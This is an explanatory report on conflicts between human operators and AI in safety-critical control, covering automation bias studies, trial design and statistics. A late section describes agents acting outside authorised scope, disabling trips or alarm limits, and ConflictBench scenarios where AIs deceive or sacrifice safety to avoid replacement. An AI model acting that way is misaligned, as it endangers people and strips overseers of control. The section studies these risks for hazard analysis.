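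The experiment supports the model's central claim that these changes can cause conflicts that pilots fail to resolve, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens. If eight of nine pilots fail, the true failure rate among similar pilots could be anywhere from 52 to over 99 per cent. The difference between the three situations is barely statistically significant. For the eight pilots who faced all three, an exact test gives a 4.9 per cent chance of a difference this large if the situations were equally hard (own calculations). Every pilot also met the situations in the same order, with the unwanted climb during the busiest part of the flight, so workload may explain some of the difference.

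The flight included only changes that the model had flagged, so it couldn't show whether the model misses any that it should have flagged. Pizziol and colleagues don't claim that it finds them all. A fuller test would include some automatic changes that the model had rated harmless.

A conflict can also distract the operator from everything else. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay) describes flight-simulator experiments in which operators in conflict with a mission management system concentrated almost entirely on the conflict and neglected visual and auditory alarms. An extra alarm on the separator may therefore be a weak safeguard once the operator and the controller are in conflict over the valve.

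### Going along with a machine that is wrong

Some conflicts end too early because the person gives in. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes two errors that result from it. In an *error of omission*, people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. An operator of the separator would make this error by ignoring a rising gauge because no alarm had sounded. In an *error of commission*, people follow incorrect advice despite evidence against it. The operator would make this error by closing the valve because the AI advised it, even though the gauge showed a low level.

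People's predictions of their own behavior are a poor guide here. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but who did so in the simulator.

A trial can reveal automation bias only if the machine is sometimes wrong. The driving experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe used a computer that made no errors, so they show how drivers accept correct interventions but not how they deal with incorrect ones.

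In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested both. Their task resembles control-room work because participants monitored patients remotely and judged who was heading for an emergency. They compared three kinds of AI support, including combinations of recommendations and explanations. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while inaccurate ones sharply reduced it. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, Morey argues that people and AI together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs badly. Testing the algorithm alone can't show whether they will.

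According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest figures on how wrong advice affects accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell much further among inexperienced readers, from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

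People's tendency to accept an AI's mistakes varies between groups and tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents from the US Military Academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's annotations. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. This suggests that in a plant, the number of steps needed to override the AI affects whether operators disagree with it at all, as well as how fast they act.

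Explanations may do little to reduce the harm from a biased model. In a clinical study that Stein reports, accurate AI support raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. If a hospital unknowingly used the biased model for more than about 20 to 28 per cent of its cases and the accurate model for the rest, it would lose more accuracy than it gained (own calculation).

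People can also trust an AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. It also found clinicians who dismissed alerts, and some whose trust collapsed after they saw the AI make an error. If a trial counted only how often operators accepted wrong advice, an operator who ignored the AI completely would get a perfect score.

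### Measuring a change of mind

To tell whether advice changed someone's judgement, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images. The experts judged half the images under time pressure.

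One way to measure the AI's influence is the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If an operator first judges the oil level to be 0.50 m, the AI gives 0.60 m and the operator settles on 0.55 m, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means the operator fully accepted it. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence as the expert's own initial estimate, and more influence under time pressure. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the prediction.

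This measure shows how far people moved their estimates but not whether they should have. Splitting the difference is sensible if two sources are independent and equally good, but not if the transmitter has drifted by 10 cm, because the operator then accepts half the error.

Rosbach and colleagues therefore also counted how often a correct initial judgement became wrong after incorrect AI advice. A judgement was correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for a common DNA test. Changes from correct to wrong made up 7 per cent of all assessments with AI. Time pressure didn't make them more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

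The 7 per cent understates how readily experts gave in, because in most assessments this kind of error was not possible. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 30 per cent of assessments, and the expert was initially right in 70 per cent of those, only 21 assessments in 100 could change from right to wrong because of the AI. Seven changes would then mean that experts yielded in a third of those 21 (own calculation, illustrative figures). The 7 per cent might also be too high, because people who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many judgements would have changed anyway.

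In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their rating of a mammogram. Some had looked again and found something they had missed, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. Both groups might reach the right answer, but only those who looked again had checked whether the AI was right. Briefly asking people for their reason after each changed decision would help to show which of them had checked.

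### Seeding a trial

For the separator, a trial could put operators in front of a realistic simulator and use cases for which the trial team knows the right answer. Each session needs cases where the AI is right, where the operator has the better information and where both are wrong (own example):

| Case | What the AI has | What the operator has | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | A correct high reading | A blocked sight gauge stuck at 0.50 m | Yield |
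| Operator right, with a fault | A false high reading caused by sand | A correct gauge | Hold firm and flush the transmitter |
| Operator right, without a fault | A correct reading and a target of 0.50 m | A telephone call about a slug of liquid | Hold firm and lower the level |
| Both misled | A reading stuck at 0.50 m | A gauge stuck at the same value by the same blockage | Notice that more oil is entering than leaving, and stop the inflow |
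| Ordinary running | A correct reading | A correct gauge | Carry on |

Most cases should be ordinary, or the operators will learn to distrust every reading. The analyst should vary the order of the cases between operators and have some operators do the same cases without the AI. Before the sessions, the analyst should write down which situations the hazard table rates as dangerous, and should include several that it rates as harmless. If operators have as much trouble with the harmless situations as with the dangerous ones, the table needs revision. The same sessions can show whether a larger measured difference between human and AI predicts longer delays or more overflows.

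In each case, the simulator pauses, and the operator records what the level is, what is causing it and what to do. The AI's conclusion then appears, the simulation resumes, and the team logs every action until the process is safe or something has gone wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends a similar record for clinical AI, with the initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that researchers can count both harmful changes and useful corrections.

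*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A trial that always uses this order could make operators look more independent than they are in a control room where the AI's output is always on screen. The team could show half the operators the AI's recommendation from the start and compare the two groups' final actions.

The results should include at least four measures:

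- *Correct yielding* is the share of cases in which the operator changes to the AI's answer, out of those where the operator was initially wrong and the AI was right.
- *Correct resistance* is the share in which the operator holds firm, out of those where the operator was initially right and the AI was wrong.
- *Delay* is the time from the first sign of trouble to an action that would resolve it.
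- *Harm* is an outcome that the team has defined in advance, such as an overflow or a broken valve.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 operators each face six cases in which the AI is right and six in which the operator has the better information, giving 240 cases of each kind. In the first kind of case, the operators are initially wrong 150 times and yield in 105 of those, so correct yielding is 70 per cent. In the second, they are initially right 200 times and hold firm in 160, so correct resistance is 80 per cent. These two rates were assumed earlier for the operator who can often tell when the AI is right, and a trial would measure them.

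The average delay makes a group look faster than it was if some operators never respond. In the interrupted descent, the three pilots who took a relevant action needed 31 seconds on average, but the other six took none (own calculation). It is better to report the share of operators who had acted by each deadline, such as 30 seconds or two minutes.

Confidence is worth recording but can't replace these measures. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5 per cent of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0 per cent when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

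### How many trials are enough

A trial without any harmful outcomes can still leave considerable risk. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of 300 harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

Even 300 independent trials without harm are consistent with a harm rate of up to about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of harm-free trials gives roughly this upper limit. If each trial represents one disagreement, a plant with 200 disagreements a year could still average up to two harmful outcomes a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials if none ends in harm, 473 if one does and 628 if two do (own calculations).

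The trials must also be independent, and 30 operators with ten cases each don't provide 300 independent trials. Someone who trusts the AI too much in one case will probably do so in the next. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.2, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 to 2.8 per cent. Bringing it back to 1 per cent would require about 84 operators with ten cases each, instead of 30 (own calculation, illustrative ρ).

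Published studies face the same problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* uses statistics that account for the similarity among each respondent's answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does the same for 20 radiology residents, and warns that the small sample may limit how widely its findings apply.

Common behaviour is much easier to study than rare harm. Suppose a plant wants to know whether a new display raises the rate of correct resistance from 60 to 80 per cent. It needs about 79 independent relevant cases with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If each operator handles six cases and ρ is again 0.2, the number doubles to 158, which requires 27 operators for each display (own calculation). A large company could manage that during regular simulator training.

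### From the simulator to rare events at work

Trials seed many more errors than operators would normally see. In the mammography experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong. If a plant's AI is wrong once in 500 decisions and an operator judges 40 an hour, the operator will see an error about every 12.5 hours. Collecting 300 errors at that rate would take 3,750 hours in the simulator (own calculation, illustrative figures).

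Raising the error rate makes a trial affordable, but it also changes how operators behave. Stein warns that an aid with 95 per cent accuracy may do the most damage after people have learned that checking it is usually unnecessary. The habit of not checking develops over months, so a one-day trial with frequent errors probably makes operators look more vigilant than they will be later. If early errors destroy their trust, the trial could also make them look too sceptical of correct advice.

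Operators in a trial should also get the same description of the AI as they would at work, because that description can affect how far they adopt the AI's bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment with 175 students in an invented diagnostic task. One group heard that the AI was 20 per cent wrong, another that it was 80 per cent correct, and a third heard nothing about its accuracy. The warning about error reduced how far people adopted the AI's bias.

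Forewarning also removes surprise. PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* describes a simulator study of 22 general-aviation pilots. Each pilot faced two stalls and two engine failures, and the briefing warned them of one of each. The pilots in the experiment by Pizziol and colleagues knew that something odd would happen, so they may have done better than similar pilots would on an ordinary flight. Airline pilots, however, have more experience with automation and might do better than they did.

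An AI can also perform differently in live use. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on who held the probe. The operators' own accuracy hardly changed, from 69.8 per cent before AI support to 69.2 per cent after. A trial with ready-made images would have missed the differences in scanning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI advice during a live scan.

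A plant can compare an operator's judgements with an AI's without letting the AI influence the operator, which avoids the danger of deliberately misleading someone running a working separator. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes a study in which more than 500 emergency nurses predicted which patients would need admission, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports that the nurses were right in 81.6 per cent of 46,912 visits and the model in 85.4 per cent, and that combining the two didn't improve performance. With those accuracies, the nurses and the model could have disagreed on anything from 4 to 33 per cent of visits (own calculation), so a plant that runs a similar comparison should log each disagreement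 and its outcome as well as the overall scores.

Even a large field study can't confirm very low accident rates directly. Pizziol and colleagues cite the aviation requirement that a catastrophic event must be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Their ten pilots flew for about two and a half hours in total, and showing such a rate from accident-free flying alone would take about three billion hours (own calculation). Simulator trials work better for comparing two displays or finding situations that confuse operators. To estimate risk, the plant can combine the yielding and resistance rates measured in the simulator with the frequency of real disagreements in its own logs. Occasional unannounced simulator drills during normal shifts would help show whether those rates still hold after operators have worked with the AI for a year.

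## When the AI learns, converses or plans

The "AI" in the process-safety calculations is a conventional controller. Wen distinguishes three types of AI and concentrates on automation that imitates human control, because that type dominates in the process industries. Wen says people interpret a situation through "comprehensive understanding", whereas the control system does so through "programmed logic".

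That description doesn't fit a *large language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, defend a recommendation and write a plan. A language model that can also operate software or equipment is an *agent*. Either can be the second decision-maker, but several assumptions behind Wen's measures don't hold for either.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

Wen's limits for actions assume a fixed rule that turns each reading into a valve position. A PID controller with the same settings and the same history of readings always gives the same output. A trained neural network usually does too, but its output can jump after a small change in the input, so its behaviour near the set level may not predict its behaviour a few centimetres away. A language model's answer also depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and often chance. Everett, Bunning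 and colleagues tested a customised version of GPT-4 with doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) and found that it could suggest different diagnoses to different participants for the same case. A single answer therefore shows only one of the recommendations the AI might make.

The measures also work best when a decision is a single number. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that recommends a list of transmission lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk. Two lists might have no line in common and affect customers in nearly the same way, while two others might differ by only one line, whose opening blacks out a town. Counting the differences between lists would wrongly rank the first disagreement as more serious.

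A conventional controller behaves the same way until someone changes its settings or software. A supplier can replace a language model overnight, and new instructions, documents or tools can also change its advice. The advice can change even when the average score stays the same. Two versions that each get 90 of 100 cases right can give different answers in up to 20 of them (own calculation). The new mistakes may be in cases where operators had learned to trust the old version.

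Finally, subtracting the human's view from the AI's makes sense only if the two are independent. An operator who discusses a problem with an AI adviser before forming an opinion has no separate view to compare. The operator can also influence the AI, in which case a plant that treats their agreement as confirmation counts the operator's opinion twice. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. Its supposedly independent list still contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it had those answers, compared with 3 per cent when it didn't.

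### How persuasion hides disagreement

In the earlier example of 200 disagreements, the AI was right in 120, the operator in 60 and neither in 20. Suppose a new version argues so convincingly that the operator adopts its answer in 90 per cent of each group before anyone logs a dispute, and prevails in the remaining cases. The results are (own calculation, illustrative figures, with the same average losses as before):

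| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in the log | 200 | 20 |
| Agreed errors | 49 | 121 |
| All wrong outcomes | 174 | 135 |
| Total loss | $245,000 | $367,400 |

In 54 of the 72 extra agreed errors, the operator was right and gave in, and in the other 18 the operator swapped one wrong answer for another. There are fewer errors overall because the AI is right more often than the operator in these disputes. But agreed errors do a lot of harm, and the new version looks ten times better in the log than it is.

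Real logs can be just as hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary-care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2 per cent of the time. They had access to the AI's output, so the figure doesn't show how often they would have reached the same diagnosis without it.

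Asking the AI for reasons can make matters worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is a concern for long operating plans.

Chatbots don't always persuade their users. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared doctors' notes with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it may still have changed some individual decisions.

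### Tool or teammate

Matthews and colleagues offer a theory of how people and AI come into conflict and reach a compromise. They argue that the course of a dispute depends on the person's *mental model* of the AI, the simplified picture people use to explain and predict what it does. The theory distinguishes two such models:

| | AI as an advanced tool | AI as a humanlike teammate |
|---|---|---|
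| Subject of the dispute | Choice of method, or how to apply it | Competing accounts of events, or roles, status and motives |
| Trust needed | In its performance | In its performance and its good intentions |
| Route to compromise | Analyse the evidence and the methods | Take the other side's perspective and work out which account is better supported |
| Helpful design | Transparency and explanations | Humanlike communication |

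For disputes over method, they use the *Brunswik lens model*, which describes a judgement as a weighted combination of cues. Suppose the separator's gauge shows 0.50 m and the transmitter shows 0.60 m. An operator who gives the gauge a weight of 0.7 and the transmitter 0.3 estimates the level at 0.53 m. An AI with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 estimates 0.58 m. Both have the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. Averaging the weights gives a compromise of 0.555 m, but if one instrument is wrong, the compromise keeps part of the error (own example).

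An operator and an AI can't average two competing explanations of events. If the AI attributes a strange reading to a drifting transmitter and the operator thinks a slug of liquid is arriving, they may have to reject one explanation. Matthews and colleagues think such disputes can become personal, for instance if the operator feels that the AI is taking over the job or belittling their work.

Their most direct evidence is a simulation in which participants judged whether urban scenes contained a threat. A robot partner gave its own assessment, which usually differed from the participant's. Some participants could ask the robot to justify itself in a scripted dialogue, and one group also heard "inner speech", a spoken account of how it had reached its assessment. The comparison groups got only a short message about how the robot worked or a statement of its good intentions. Both dialogue and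 inner speech damaged the collaboration, although the researchers had expected them to increase trust and compromise.

Matthews and colleagues suggest that the robot's inner speech made it seem like an obstructive teammate, whereas people who saw it as a tool could accept that it was fallible. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after an unexpected result, and participants may instead have found the robot's reasons unconvincing. Inner speech has had positive effects in more cooperative settings with physical robots. In an air-traffic simulation, people were more willing to accept advice from agents that were more humanlike but lower in rank.

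They call the theory preliminary and say it can't yet support specific design recommendations. There is little evidence on how a humanlike mental model affects reasoning and conflict, and no standard questionnaire separates trust in performance from trust in intentions. People may switch between the two mental models during a session. Much of the research comes from military and security tasks.

The theory predicts that operators who distrust the AI will complain about its analysis if they see it as a tool, and about its motives if they see it as a teammate. A plant could test these predictions. For a control room, the tool model looks like the better default, because it focuses disputes on readings and methods that people can check.

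### Trials with language-model advisers

The clearest figures on wrong advice from language models come from medicine. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

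Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had training and were free to ignore the AI. If all of that difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower (own calculation).

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.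 The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the rating made the difference. It suggests that a plant could use other models to decide which recommendations to check more closely, although those models may share the adviser's mistakes.

Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. The 70 American doctors in the study scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it gave the first. The difference between the last two was not significant overall, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Recording the human judgement first may therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice.

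The second-opinion group also shows that chat logs are a poor measure of influence. Fourteen of its 43 doctors entered only the required information and never discussed the case with the AI, yet all 14 changed an answer after reading its analysis. Across the group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI in conditions closer to live work. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an AI listened and displayed suggestions. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the AI and 62.3 per cent without it. The doctors without the AI could not look anything up, so the comparison probably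 favours the AI. The company that makes the AI is also one of the study's listed affiliations.

The AI also ran during the other consultations, with its advice hidden from the doctors. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who couldn't. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Still, without the hidden comparison, all 55.8 per cent might have looked like over-reliance, although many of those errors would probably have happened anyway. A plant could use the same comparison to separate mistakes that operators and the AI make independently from mistakes that the AI's advice leads operators to make.

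### Advisers for grids and reactors

Published work on power grids and nuclear plants focuses more on what the AI can do. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, connect agents to a grid simulator at the French transmission operator RTE. The agents can set up a study, run it and retrieve the results under human supervision. Picault and Goubet plan to evaluate them with technical measures and feedback from practitioners. Lee, Cha and colleagues, in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, tested whether an agent could correct an abnormal boron concentration and write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. They report that the agent could execute commands and adapt the operating parameters, but such results don't show whether an operator would catch a bad command.

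In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They were split into four equal groups with different levels of support, which included alarm filtering, on-screen procedures and AI. Using the same design with a language-model adviser that is sometimes wrong would help separate the adviser's effect from that of a better alarm screen.

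In the meantime, engineers can have conventional tools check the AI's plans. The wildfire study uses its language model to generate candidate plans, which grid-analysis software can then verify. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that project participants favoured a similar defence in depth for high-stakes decisions, with rule-based layers or physics models corroborating the AI's output. These checks cover only what the software represents, so a switching plan could satisfy every electrical limit and still fail to account for a repair crew working on one of the lines.

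### Conflicts over goals and scope

An AI can have a goal that conflicts with the operator's even if, as Wen holds, it lacks value judgement. The separator's controller already has a goal, which is to maintain the set level, but it can act only by moving a valve. An agent with access to the control software might reach the same goal by changing an alarm limit or switching off a trip, if its permissions allow it.

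In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Such cases show that an agent can pursue its goal in a way nobody approved, even without a broken component or an intruder. They don't show how often this would happen in a plant, because that depends on the agent's task, tools and permissions. An agent that can only display text can't move a valve itself, but it may persuade an operator to move it.

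*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts of this kind in 150 simulated scenarios. In one, an industrial AI can prevent an explosion only by diverting power in a way that destroys its own system. In another, a research AI faces an ethics review and can hide information to avoid being replaced. The agents act step by step, and another model judges whether they consistently put human interests first.

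With text and video, GPT-5 did so in 84.3 per cent of the scenarios that set the AI's survival against human safety, and in 61.5 per cent of those where deception would protect the AI. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 74.5 and 11.5 per cent. Failures occurred after about five steps on average, so a single-question test could easily miss them.

These percentages are not estimates for industrial operation. GPT-5 helped write the scenarios, judged the results and was one of the models tested. No human operator took part, and newer models may behave differently. The scenarios also force a stark choice that would rarely arise in a plant. For a hazard study, they are mainly useful as a source of questions, such as what an agent might do if it had to bypass a safeguard to finish its task.

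Wen's action difference is likely to miss this kind of conflict. If an agent changes an alarm limit that the operator isn't thinking about, there is no human action to subtract. The plant should instead list what the agent may do and have the control system reject everything else, whatever the agent's reasons. The plant can then count and investigate each rejected attempt.

### A start-up sequence the operator doubts

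For an adviser that writes plans, the assessment needs four changes:

1. Record the operator's plan and reasons before the AI's plan appears, and keep them out of the AI's input.
2. Put the same question to the AI several times, in fresh sessions.
3. Compare what each plan would do to the process.
4. Repeat the assessment whenever the model, its instructions, its documents or its permissions change.

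Suppose the separator is empty after a long shutdown. The adviser recommends opening the inlet valve to 40 per cent, filling the tank to 0.50 m, opening the oil outlet and switching the controller to automatic. The operator suspects that a slug of liquid has collected in the pipeline. The operator's recorded plan starts with the same valve opening but holds the level at 0.20 m, with the outlet draining the normal inflow, until the slug has passed.

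At first, Wen's measures show no conflict, because both parties read an empty tank and want the same valve position. If the level rises by 2 mm a second, the plans first diverge 100 seconds after the start. The analyst can find the disagreement before anyone opens the valve by comparing the whole plans.

The analyst asks the adviser for a plan in 20 fresh sessions and runs each plan through a simulator, with and without a slug that would raise the level by 0.55 m. An automatic trip closes the inlet at 0.80 m, but the table shows what would happen if it failed (own example, illustrative figures):

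| Recommended plan | Sessions | Without a slug | With a slug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill to 0.50 m, then open the outlet | 14 | 0.50 m | Overflow |
| Pause at 0.20 m, then fill | 5 | 0.50 m | 0.75 m |
| Leave the outlet closed and the controller in manual | 1 | Overflow | Overflow |

The adviser recommended the operator's plan in a quarter of the 20 sessions. In one session it produced a plan that would overfill the tank even without a slug. One dangerous plan in 20 sessions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, so this plan needs a safeguard even if it never appears again. Agreement among the other 14 sessions doesn't show that the majority plan is right, because the same model can repeat the same oversight in every session.

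The comparison reduces the main dispute to how likely a slug is. Suppose the pause costs $500 in lost production, a trip costs $5,000, an overflow costs $500,000 and the trip fails one time in a hundred. A slug during the adviser's plan would then cost about $10,000 on average, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance of a slug is above 5 per cent. If records show that a slug follows one in five long shutdowns, the expected loss from the adviser's plan is $2,000, four times the cost of the pause (own calculation, illustrative figures).

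The operator could also tell the adviser about the slug, but if the adviser then revises its plan, it might be responding to the evidence or just to the operator's opinion. To find out which, the analyst can run two more sets of fresh sessions, one giving the adviser only the facts, such as the length of the shutdown and the past frequency of slugs, and the other giving it only the statement that the operator would prefer to pause. If the adviser changes its plan as often when given only the opinion as when given only the facts, its agreement adds little to the operator's case.

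If the dispute continues, the inlet can stay closed while someone else decides. Wen suggests submitting conflicts to a third party, who should be a person outside the human-AI system. A shift supervisor could settle a dispute over a start-up, which can usually wait, but probably not a valve dispute that has to end within seconds.

After a model update, the analyst repeats the same sessions and adds new cases, since the supplier may have tuned the model to the old ones. Twenty sessions can reveal a large change in the usual plan but not a modest change in a rare one. If dangerous plans rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time (own calculation). The analyst should therefore run many more sessions for the situations that could cause the greatest loss.

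The plant also needs to test the new version with a few operators. Even if its plans are better, the measured rates at which operators yielded to or resisted the old version may no longer apply, because the new version may explain its plans more persuasively.
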